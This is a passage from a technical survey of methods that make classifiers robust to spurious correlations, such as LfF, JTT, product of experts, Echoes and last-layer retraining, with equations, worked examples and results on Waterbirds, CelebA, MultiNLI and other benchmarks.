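*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) pursues the same aim of controlling the worst loss over all subpopulations of a given size, without requiring the subpopulations to be specified. *DORO* (2021) states the guarantee that if $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group, CVaR is at least as large as the loss of the worst group. This holds because spreading the weight evenly over a group with share $\pi_g\ge\alpha$ gives each member $1/(\pi_g n)$, which is within the limit. The worst choice of weights therefore gives a loss at least as high as that group's.

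When Liu and colleagues applied CVaR DRO to Waterbirds, the guarantee did not cover the group that matters, waterbirds on land. They tuned $\alpha$ and got the best validation result at 0.2, but this group makes up only 1.2% of the training set. On CelebA, the best $\alpha$ was 0.00852, exactly the share of blond men.

The samples that CVaR DRO emphasises also keep changing, because it reselects the fraction with the highest loss at every step. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the selected samples during training, and at some points only 20% of these birds were selected. This is probably because up-weighting a sample lowers its loss, which removes it from the selection and lets its loss rise again. On CelebA, the selection was as large as the group of blond men but contained only 13% of them.

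### Learning from Failure: a network kept biased on purpose

*Learning from Failure* (LfF), by Nam and colleagues, trains two networks. The first, $f_B$, is trained to be as biased as possible. The samples it gets wrong receive more weight in training the second, $f_D$, which is meant to be unbiased. $f_D$ can then improve without erasing the evidence of which samples conflict with the bias.

An ordinary network is not biased enough to play the part of $f_B$, because it eventually learns or memorises the conflicting samples. LfF therefore trains $f_B$ with *generalised cross-entropy* (GCE), where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label:

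$$\text{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p$. At $q=1$ it is $1-p$, which is half the mean absolute error between the predicted probabilities and the label.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, designed the loss for training on partly wrong labels. Cross-entropy emphasises samples whose labels disagree with the prediction, so the network ends up fitting the wrong labels. Mean absolute error resists this but learns very slowly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% in seven. An intermediate $q$ is a compromise between the two losses. Nam and colleagues took $q=0.7$ from that work but used the loss to keep $f_B$ biased. In a biased dataset,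 the samples whose labels disagree with the early predictions are the conflicting ones, which $f_B$ is supposed to ignore.

The effect is visible in the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=p^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

Under cross-entropy, a sample pushes up the network's output for the correct class with strength $1-p$. Under GCE the strength is $p^{q}(1-p)$.

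| Probability of the correct label | Push under cross-entropy | Push under GCE, $q=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

GCE removes the push from samples that the network gets badly wrong, rather than strengthening the push from samples it already gets right. The push is greatest at $p=q/(1+q)$, or 0.41 here, and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Once $f_B$ has learned the colour rule and gives a red 7 a 0.1% probability of being a 7, that image has less than a hundredth of the influence it would have under cross-entropy, so training does little to make $f_B$ memorise it.

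For each batch, LfF makes two updates:

1. Update $f_B$ with the GCE loss.
2. Update $f_D$ with cross-entropy, multiplying the loss of each sample by its *relative difficulty*

$$W(x)=\frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\text{CE}(f_D(x),y)}$$

Suppose $f_B$ gives the correct label of an aligned sample a probability of 0.99, and $f_D$ gives it 0.6. The losses are 0.010 and 0.511, so the weight is $0.010/0.521\approx 0.02$. For a conflicting sample with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.3, the losses are 3.00 and 1.20, and the weight is 0.71. If 99.5% of samples are aligned, there are 199 aligned samples for each conflicting one, and these weights would raise the conflicting share of the total weight from 0.5% to about 16%. If $f_B$ were more confident and gave the aligned samples a probability of 0.9999, their weight would drop to 0.0002 and the conflicting samples would carry 95% of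 the total.

The formula needs no tuned constant. The weight it gives fluctuates from batch to batch, so Nam and colleagues smooth each sample's losses with a moving average before computing it.

### How well Learning from Failure works

The table gives unbiased accuracy averaged over three runs. Group DRO and REPAIR both use bias labels. REPAIR reweights the samples to minimise the mutual information between those labels and the network's features.

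| Dataset | Aligned | Ordinary training | LfF | REPAIR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 82.51% | 84.50% |
| Colored MNIST | 98% | 62.29% | 80.48% | 72.86% | 76.30% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 56.40% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | 95% | 45.24% | 59.95% | 48.74% | 53.15% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | 98% | 30.21% | 49.43% | 37.89% | 40.19% |
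| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | 99.5% | 17.93% | 31.66% | 26.26% | 29.26% |

The gain over ordinary training is large in every case. The lead over group DRO at 99.5% alignment is less certain on the digits, where one result varied by 2.0 points between runs and the other by 2.7. On version 2 of Corrupted CIFAR-10, the two methods perform about the same, at 34.1% and 34.3%.

Group DRO optimises a different measure and also has very little data per group here. At 99.5% alignment, 300 of the 60,000 digits conflict with the bias, and they are spread over 90 groups. A network can easily memorise the roughly three images in each group. LfF pools all 300. LfF's score also depends on the implementation, since Lee and colleagues got only 52.5% at the same alignment.

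Nam and colleagues tested what GCE contributes by training $f_B$ with ordinary cross-entropy instead. At 99% alignment, accuracy on coloured digits fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than the 50.3% from ordinary training. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 it fell from 41.4% to 25.2%, against 22.7% for ordinary training. Nearly all of the benefit depends on keeping the auxiliary network biased. This is consistent with their learning curves, where the GCE network stayed near chance on conflicting digits while an ordinary network reached about 50% accuracy, which made its loss a poor guide to which digits conflict.

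Weighting the samples also matters. Accuracy on coloured digits at 99.5% alignment was only 36.4% when the biased network was kept but the weighting was replaced with the rule from RUBi, which alters the predictions.

LfF also worked when the bias was less obvious. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with the mildest image damage and 99% alignment, it raised accuracy from 35.4% to 52.1%, almost as large a gain as with the most severe damage.

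LfF does well on photographs, but the methods' scores are closer together. For hair colour in CelebA, LfF raised bias-conflicting accuracy from 52.5% to 81.2%, and group DRO reached 83.4%. On the action photographs in BAR, LfF raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. ReBias scored 59.7%, and the difference between it and LfF is within the variation between runs.

### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues dropped both the special loss and the simultaneous training. Their method, *Just Train Twice* (JTT), runs ERM two times:

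1. Train an identification model $\hat f_{\text{id}}$ on the whole training set, but stop after $T$ epochs. Collect the *error set* $E$ of training samples that it misclassifies.
2. Train a final model on the same data with each sample in $E$ repeated $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

$$J(\theta)=\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

Stopping early keeps the first model biased, as GCE does in LfF. A network trained for long enough would memorise the exceptions and leave the error set empty. On Waterbirds, the chosen settings were 60 epochs and an up-weighting factor of 100, with a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights. Stopping anywhere between 40 and 60 epochs worked well, while stopping much earlier or later gave a less informative error set. The best settings were one epoch and a factor of 50 on CelebA, and two epochs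 and a factor of 6 on the two language datasets.

The table compares average accuracy with worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues tuned the methods on validation data with group labels.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 72.6% | 75.9% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds, average | 97.3% | 96.0% | 91.2% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
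| CelebA, worst group | 47.2% | 64.4% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| CelebA, average | 95.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 67.9% | 68.0% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| MultiNLI, average | 82.4% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 78.6% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 57.4% | 60.5% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |
| CivilComments, average | 92.6% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 91.1% | 88.9% |

JTT has the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods that train without group labels on all four datasets. On average, it closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Its average accuracy is 1.5 to 7.6 points lower than ERM's. On CelebA, group DRO has higher average and worst-group accuracy than JTT, so part of JTT's drop in average accuracy there comes from not knowing the groups.

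### What the error set contains

Ideally, JTT's error set would consist of conflicting samples. On Waterbirds, it contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, a *recall* of 87.5%. But these birds make up only 19.1% of the error set (its *precision*), so the set contains about 257 images. Repeating each of them 100 times increases the number of training images per epoch from 4,795 to about 30,200. Of these, 4,907 show waterbirds on land, which raises the share of such images from 1.2% to 16%.

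Liu and colleagues also report how much more common each group is in the error set than in the training data. One can estimate the make-up of the error set from these ratios.

| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set | Share after up-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 1–2% | 13% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 53% | 48% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 27% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19% | 16% |

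More than half of the error set is aligned. It includes waterbirds on water because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, and an early-stopped network tends to favour the common class. Up-weighting these waterbirds is useful. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, although the other settings had been tuned for the full set.

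The last column of the table suggests why the mixture works. Waterbirds now outnumber landbirds on both backgrounds, by 48 to 23 on water and 16 to 13 on land. A classifier that sees only the background can therefore be no more accurate than one that always answers "waterbird".

A comparison with true group labels also shows that JTT's success comes partly from correcting the class imbalance, which is unrelated to background or gender. When Liu and colleagues used the labels to up-weight exactly the conflicting samples, they reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA. JTT, with its imprecise error set, reached 86.7% and 81.1%.

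The individual images in the error set hardly matter. Replacing each one with a random image from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only to 86%. Accuracy dropped markedly when the replacements for aligned images could come from either aligned group. Most of those replacements would have been landbirds on land, by far the larger of the two groups.

JTT changes the training data differently in each of the four datasets. The same arithmetic gives the figures for all four, using recall, precision, the group's original share and the up-weighting factor.

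| Dataset | Error set as share of training data | Worst group's share before | Worst group's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 1.2% | 16% |
| CelebA | 9% | 0.9% | 8% |
| MultiNLI | 31% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| CivilComments | 11% | 0.9% | 3.4% |

On MultiNLI, the first model misclassifies almost a third of the training pairs. The worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, is about twice as common among these errors as in the training data, compared with sixteen times for waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset. This difference helps explain why JTT gains least on MultiNLI.

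CivilComments is an unusual case. Among comments that mention a demographic identity, the error set contains about 96% of the toxic ones and at most 1% of the others, whichever identity they mention. The first model had therefore classified nearly every comment as non-toxic, and JTT balanced the labels by upweighting the toxic class by a factor of six. Liu and colleagues note that label balancing alone matches group DRO on this dataset, so the 95% of the gap that JTT closes on CivilComments is not evidence that it detected the bias.

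This also makes JTT's result depend on a poorly trained first model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) left JTT out of their CivilComments tests because their ERM network misclassified only about 3% of the samples, too few for the up-weighted training to converge. Liu and colleagues had used the validation set to choose optimisers for the first and final models separately, and had ended up with a different one for each.

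### Fixed and recomputed error sets

CVaR DRO and JTT both up-weight samples with high loss, but on Waterbirds CVaR DRO gains only 3 points over ERM, while JTT gains 14. Liu and colleagues suspected that JTT does better because it keeps its error set fixed. To test this, they replaced the error set every $K$ epochs with the current errors of the *final* model and retuned all settings for each $K$.

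| Epochs between updates | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 77.1% | 72.1% | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| Average accuracy | 89.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |

Frequent updates lower JTT's performance to the level of CVaR DRO. Rare updates do no harm, and the score at 50 epochs is higher than standard JTT's 86.7%. These results come from one dataset, and the dip from 10 to 20 epochs suggests that they are noisy, but the difference between 20 and 30 epochs is hard to explain by noise alone.

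LfF updates its sample weights in every batch and still beats CVaR DRO on three of the four datasets. Constant updating may therefore be harmful only when the errors come from the network being de-biased. As that network learns the samples that conflict with the bias, its errors become less useful for identifying the bias, while those of a separate biased network remain useful.

### Product of experts

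Research on language tasks has produced a softer use of a biased model. It adjusts the prediction for each sample, not its weight. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, start from a known bias. They train a simple *bias-only model* on features that should not decide the answer, such as the number of words two sentences share. During training, they multiply its probabilities $b$ by the probabilities $p$ of the main network, class by class, and rescale the result:

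$$\hat p=\text{softmax}(\log p+\log b)$$

The loss applies to this *product of experts* $\hat p$, but only the main network changes. At test time it works alone.

With cross-entropy, each sample now pushes the main network's output for the correct class with strength $1-\hat p$ in place of $1-p$. For two classes this gives:

| Bias-only model's probability for the correct label | Main network's probability | Ordinary push | Push with product |
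|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

When the bias-only model is confident and right, the sample contributes little to the main network's training. When it is undecided, training proceeds as usual. When it is confident and wrong, the main network still receives a large gradient after it has got the answer right, because its prediction must also outweigh the bias-only model's wrong one. Weighting the sample cannot sustain the gradient in the same way, since a weight only multiplies a gradient that has already shrunk to 0.05.

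Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Let $x^b$ be the biased part of the input and $x^{-b}$ everything else. If the two are independent within each class $c$, then

$$p(c\mid x)\;\propto\;p(c\mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c\mid x^{b})}{p(c)}$$

If the classes are equally common, the factor $p(c)$ drops out. The bias-only model supplies $p(c\mid x^b)$, so to fit the data the main network has to supply $p(c\mid x^{-b})$, the prediction from everything except the bias. The product assumes that $x^b$ and $x^{-b}$ are independent *given the class*, so unlike marginal HSIC, it does not penalise a correct classifier for the correlation between bias and label.

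Clark and colleagues built a case where the condition fails. They added artificial tokens to MultiNLI sentence pairs in three ways. In *Indicator*, a token at the start indicates the correct class 80% of the time. In *Excluder*, it indicates the correct class only 3% of the time, so it rules out one of the three classes. In *Dependent*, the token is informative for most pairs and random for the rest. Another token, which the bias-only model does not use, shows which pairs are which. The table gives accuracy when the biased token is random. *Reweighting*, a simple alternative, weights each sample by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label.

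| Method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Learned-Mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Training on unbiased tokens | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Excluder shows a general limit of reweighting. The bias-only model gives the correct class a probability of about one half on nearly every sample, so the weights are nearly equal and reweighting does little. The product still works because it uses the whole distribution over the classes, including the low probability of one of them.

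In Dependent, the product overcompensates. The extra token indicates when the main network's partner is unreliable, and the main network learns to cancel the partner's contribution by favoring other classes. On test data, it gave the class named by the token an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give a third.

*Learned-Mixin* (spelled LearnedMixin in the comparisons with ReBias) lets the network decide how far to trust its partner:

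$$\hat p=\text{softmax}\big(\log p+g(x)\log b\big)$$

The factor $g(x)\ge0$ is computed from the main network's last hidden layer. In Dependent, it settled at 1.9 where the token was informative and 0 where it was random, and the overcompensation disappeared. However, the network can also set $g$ to zero everywhere and learn the bias itself. To prevent this, the Learned-Mixin +H variant penalizes the entropy of $\text{softmax}(g(x)\log b)$, which pushes the bias-only part away from uniform predictions.

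On VQA-CP, a set of questions about pictures where the typical answer to each type of question changes between training and test, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.7% with Learned-Mixin and to 52.1% with the penalty added. The plain product reached only 39.9%. On reading passages with misleading sentences added, Learned-Mixin learned to ignore the biased model and brought no improvement. Adding the penalty raised the score from 42.5 to 51.8 on those passages but lowered it by almost 5 points on ordinary ones. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the strength of the penalty on the test sets, so the figures for that variant are optimistic.

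### A weak learner in place of a known bias

These methods still require someone to know the bias. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, replace the bias-only model with a *weak learner*, an ordinary network too small to learn the task well. Their main network was BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, and the weak learner was TinyBERT, with 4 million. They trained the weak learner on MultiNLI, where it reached 67% accuracy against 84% for BERT-base. They then froze it and trained the main network in a product of experts with it.

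To see what the weak learner had learned, they sorted 1,000 training pairs that it got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted "contradiction" for 46% of them, and nearly all of these had a negation word in the second sentence. It had predicted "entailment" for 51%, and in most of these the two sentences shared at least five words. Earlier researchers had found both biases by hand. The weak learner also seemed to associate words such as "dull" and "boring" with contradiction.

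The main test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. The second sentence follows from the first in half of the pairs, so a model that relies on shared words gets only that half right. Sanh and colleagues averaged their results over six runs.

| Training | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak learner alone | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
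| BERT-base, ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT-base, product | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT-base, product plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

Accuracy on the difficult half of HANS doubled but fell by 17 points on the other half, so overall accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. This is as good as the 67.9% that Clark and colleagues obtained with a bias-only model built for shared words, but accuracy on MultiNLI fell somewhat more. Adding the ordinary loss back recovers most of the drop on MultiNLI but removes about half of the gain on the difficult pairs.

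The benefit may be specific to shared words, since the product changed accuracy by less than half a point on a harder subset of the MultiNLI test data.

A large network can also serve as the weak learner if it is trained on little data. Sanh and colleagues cite concurrent work that used a full-sized BERT trained on only 2,000 examples and got similar results (55.2% on the difficult half of HANS and 80.7% on MultiNLI). All these methods need an auxiliary model that learns the shortcut and little else, and they can get one by using a special loss, early stopping, a small network or a small sample.

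These methods also need training examples that contradict the bias. Sanh and colleagues added a token that indicated the correct label in a chosen share of 20,000 training pairs. Once that share reached 60%, the product of experts was more robust to the token than ordinary training. As the share approached 100%, almost no pairs remained in which the token was wrong, and the product of experts' accuracy fell too.

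In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava tested the product again with BERT and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained model of the same kind. Their bias-only model used surface patterns that a language model proposed and statistical tests confirmed, so no person had to name the bias. The product raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.0% for RoBERTa. On CivilComments, it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 66.0%, but retraining only the last layer on data balanced by the same patterns reached 71.8%. On HANS, however, retraining the last layer brought no gain.

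## How up-weighting fails and how it has been repaired

Up-weighting helps only if the large weights fall on conflicting samples and still influence the network at the end of training. Either condition can fail. Some repairs improve the sample weights, and others correct only the network's last layer.

### When the biased model memorises the exceptions

JTT and LfF find conflicting samples through the errors of a biased model, so that model has to keep getting them wrong. In *Echoes*, Hu, Tu and Sang (2023) tracked the training errors of such models over 30 epochs on two datasets. These were CelebA, with smiling as the target and gender and age as the biases, and UrbanCars, composite pictures in which the background and a second object both correlate with the type of car. Errors on conflicting images fell during training under both ordinary cross-entropy and the GCE loss that LfF uses. The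 network trained with cross-entropy ended with almost no errors on the conflicting images in CelebA.

A network stopped after one or two epochs has not yet fully learned the bias, so it still misclassifies some aligned samples. These samples are so numerous that even a low error rate among them fills the error set with images that should not be up-weighted. Finding a better stopping point requires a validation set with bias labels.

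*Echoes* keeps the biased model biased by changing its training data. After each epoch it updates the weight $w_B$ of every sample:

$$w_B(x)\leftarrow\begin{cases}w_B(x) & \text{if } f_B(x)=y\\ \alpha\,w_B(x) & \text{if } f_B(x)\neq y\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, each mistake halves the sample's influence, so the model learns less from it and will probably get it wrong again. The rule skips any class with a high error rate, since errors there may only mean that the network has not learned the class yet. Losing data does little harm to the biased model. A network trained on a tenth of the CelebA images classified 94.0% of aligned test faces correctly, compared with 98.4% for one trained on all of them.

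The target network trains alongside the biased model, with each sample weighted by $1/w_B$ and the weights rescaled so that every class has the same total. Before rescaling, a sample that the biased model has misclassified in ten epochs has a weight of 1,024.

The table gives unbiased accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. Group DRO is the only method here that uses bias labels.

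| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | LfF | JTT | Echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 76.0 / 36.0% | 76.2 / 37.9% | 75.0 / 35.5% | 77.8 / 38.7% | 69.5 / 58.7% |
| CelebA, narrow eyes | 60.6 / 13.1% | 59.8 / 13.1% | 61.2 / 14.7% | 61.5 / 12.5% | 62.1 / 48.3% |
| CelebA, arched eyebrows | 61.9 / 9.6% | 60.4 / 12.3% | 60.8 / 14.9% | 62.4 / 12.8% | 58.0 / 35.5% |
| UrbanCars | 60.6 / 19.2% | 60.7 / 20.8% | 64.0 / 35.7% | 69.5 / 33.3% | 63.2 / 48.5% |
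| BFFHQ, 0.5% conflicting | 72.8 / 35.6% | – | 73.4 / 33.2% | 76.0 / 40.8% | 71.7 / 48.8% |

Echoes raises worst-group accuracy in every row, by 13 to 35 points over ordinary training, but it often lowers accuracy on other groups. On the smiling task, unbiased accuracy falls by 6.5 points.

A separate measurement supports the explanation that memorisation was the problem. On *new* conflicting faces, the biased model from Echoes scored 65.5%, an ordinary network 68.5%, and one trained with GCE 68.4%, so all three had learned the bias to a similar degree. They differed on the conflicting training images, which only the Echoes model kept getting wrong.

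### When high loss means a wrong label or a hard sample

The Echoes rule also halves the weight of a mislabelled image each time the biased model's prediction differs from its label. The image then gets a very large weight when the target network is trained. LfF and JTT have the same problem.

Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, measured the damage from wrong labels by replacing a share of the training labels with random ones. If 1% of coloured digits conflict with the bias and 10% receive a random label, 9% of all labels are wrong, because a random label is correct one time in ten. Wrong labels then outnumber the digits that conflict with the bias by about nine to one. Ahn and Yun ran LfF on coloured digits and JTT on Waterbirds, using each method's published code and settings. As the share of random labels grew, both methods came to perform worse than ordinary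 training.

Label noise does not harm every method this much. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) gave random labels to 1% of a set of coloured digits that otherwise all followed the colour rule. Several de-biasing methods still scored perfectly on test data of the same kind, and the paper concludes that the harm depends on the method's strategy.

Cleaning the labels first does not help. Ahn and Yun applied methods that detect wrong labels, and these removed nearly all of about 5,000 of them but also discarded many conflicting samples, for the same reason: the network found them hard to learn. When the experimenters used bias labels to give the conflicting samples fifty times their normal weight, the cleaning methods kept them. So they put de-biasing before cleaning, and based it on a score that ignores the given label:

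1. Train a biased model briefly on all the data. Then, before each epoch, separate low-loss from high-loss samples by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the losses, and continue training on the low-loss ones.
2. Compute the entropy of the model's prediction for each sample, $H(x)=-\sum_c f_B(x)_c\log f_B(x)_c$, and draw samples with probability proportional to it.
3. Train the final model on these draws with a loss that tolerates wrong labels. They chose GCE, which here serves its original purpose.

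Suppose the biased model gives a red 3 a 99% probability of being a 3 and divides the rest evenly among the other digits. The entropy is 0.08 whether or not the label is correct. If the model gives a red 7 a 50% probability of being a 3 and a 50% probability of being a 7, the entropy is 0.69, and the final model trains on that image about nine times as often as on the red 3.

This raised unbiased accuracy from 39.2% to 91.8% on coloured digits with 1% conflicting samples and 10% random labels. It raised accuracy from 54.4% to 62.3% on the action photographs in BAR, also with noisy labels.

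However, entropy can only identify a conflicting sample if the conflict makes the biased model less confident. A model that used only colour would be equally confident about every red digit. The method therefore needs a biased model that has learned a little about shape, whereas Echoes and LfF work best with one that has learned nothing about it.

Difficult samples with correct labels need a different treatment. Fazla and Hashemi give each sample two scores, one for how hard its bias attribute is to learn and one for its target attribute. They train a biased network $f_s$ and, after each epoch, set the weight of sample $i$ to

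$$\lambda_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\text{median}_j\,\ell_j}\right)$$

A sample with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with five times that loss gets 0.007. The method then freezes $f_s$ and trains a second network $f_c$ in a product of experts with it, so $f_c$ has to learn what the bias cannot explain. Each sample's two scores are its average losses over the training of the two networks.

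The algorithm uses the scores to choose which samples to keep for ordinary training. It clusters samples by the biased network's losses to separate probable conflicting samples from probable aligned ones. It first takes samples at random from the conflicting cluster, then fills any remaining places from the aligned cluster according to the second score. For large selections, it takes the aligned samples whose target attribute is easiest to recognise, because an obvious background behind a hard-to-recognise bird makes the network more likely to rely on the background. For small selections, it draws aligned samples from all levels of difficulty to preserve variety.

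The next table shows the worst-group accuracy of ordinary, class-balanced training on different selections. In the coloured digits, 0.5% of samples are conflicting. MetaShift contains photographs sorted by context.

| Training samples | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
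| 10% with the largest early errors | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| 10% balanced with group labels | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10% chosen by the two scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

In the third row, choosing samples by error alone works on Waterbirds but does worse than choosing at random on MetaShift and UrbanCars. Two scores avoid this problem and match or beat a selection balanced using true group labels, although the balanced selection's result on coloured digits varied by 14 points between runs.

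Fazla and Hashemi stress that their method needs only 10% of the training data, but this applies only to the last step. They first train two networks on the whole dataset to compute the scores, so the saving comes only when others reuse the selection. The smaller selection also lowers average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.0% to 92.8%.

Wrong labels remain a problem. A landbird on land that is labeled "waterbird" has a high loss under the biased network and probably falls in the conflicting cluster, where the algorithm chooses at random without using the second score.

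### When the weights stop mattering

Even perfectly chosen weights can lose their effect if training continues long enough. Byrd and Lipton drew attention to this problem for deep networks in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier for two classes, coded $y=\pm1$, that can separate all its training data.

Write the classifier's parameters as $\theta=s\,u$, where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $s$ is the size. Let $m_i=y_i\,u\cdot x_i$ be the *margin* of sample $i$, its distance from the decision boundary, which is positive when the classification is correct. For large $s$, the weighted cross-entropy of the sample is approximately

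$$w_i\,e^{-s\,m_i}=\exp\!\left[-s\left(m_i-\frac{\log w_i}{s}\right)\right]$$

Giving a sample the weight $w_i$ therefore has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by $\log w_i/s$. For a weight of 100, this shift is 0.46 when $s=10$ and 0.046 when $s=100$. Once every sample is on the correct side, increasing $s$ always reduces the loss, so $s$ keeps growing during training and the shift shrinks towards zero. In the limit only the smallest margin matters, and training approaches the boundary that maximizes it. That boundary is the same for any fixed positive weights.

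The boundary with the largest margin may still depend on the bias, as it does in the noisy linear example of Bayat and colleagues.

Recomputing the weights during training doesn't solve the problem if they stay between fixed positive limits, because $\log w_i$ is then bounded as well. The effect does fade, but slowly, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as $s$ grows, so $s$ increases only with the logarithm of training time. Echoes may avoid the problem because its weights have no fixed limit. Each further mistake by the biased model adds 0.69 to the target network's $\log w_i$ before rescaling.

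Early stopping ends training while $s$ is still small. A penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the size of the parameters keeps $s$ finite, however long training lasts. The losses then cannot all reach zero, and the weights determine which losses training reduces most. If $\lambda$ is very small, $s$ becomes large and the weights lose most of their influence again.

The linear argument is only a guide for deep networks, because their features change during training. It is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, where group DRO was no better than ERM until they strengthened the penalty. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, report a related failure on Waterbirds, where group DRO's worst-group accuracy on validation images became unstable after about 100 epochs while its training accuracy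 stayed close to 100%. They object that strong penalties and early stopping need a lot of tuning, and propose applying group DRO only to a part of the network too small to memorise much.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. A network that classifies birds by their background may still have features that describe the bird but give them too little weight. In that case, replacing the last layer is enough to correct this.

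Nguyen and colleagues split the training data in two. They train the whole network by ERM on one part, then freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer with group DRO on the other part, which has group labels. In their Waterbirds example, the second part is 30% of the training set. They note that Kirichenko and colleagues discovered a similar procedure at the same time. That procedure became known as deep feature reweighting (DFR) and usually takes its group-labelled samples from the validation set.

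The separate data matter because the network has memorised its training samples, so their features lead to the correct answer whether or not the network relies on the bird. When Nguyen and colleagues plotted the features of Waterbirds images, the conflicting groups were more clearly separated from the aligned ones in unseen images than in training images.

The new data must also be balanced, or at least reweighted, since a new last layer trained on data with the old correlation can still reduce its loss by using the bias. In *ShortcutProbe* (2025), Zheng, Ye and Zhang tested DFR with only class labels. On CelebA its worst-group accuracy was 72.2%, far below the 88.3% that other papers report for DFR with group labels. The gap was smaller on Waterbirds, at 90.3% compared with 92.9%, because the Waterbirds validation set, like its test set, spreads each kind of bird evenly over both backgrounds,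 so balancing the classes also balances the groups. Any method that retrains on this set therefore receives data without the bias, even if it uses no group labels.

*ShortcutProbe* tries to remove the shortcut without group labels or balanced data. For each class $y$, it collects samples that the network correctly assigns to $y$ and samples of other classes that it wrongly assigns to $y$. If the network calls both ducks and sparrows on lakes "waterbirds", what they have in common is probably the lake. The method then looks for a small set of directions in feature space, the columns of a matrix $A$, that capture the common part. For a feature vector $v$, that part is the projection

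$$s=A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}v$$

Training adjusts $A$ until the old last layer still answers $y$ when it receives only $s$, with a penalty that keeps $s$ close to $v$. The method then retrains the last layer to minimise

$$\lambda\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(v)}{\mathcal{L}(s)}$$

so that the loss is low on the full features and high on the suspected shortcut.

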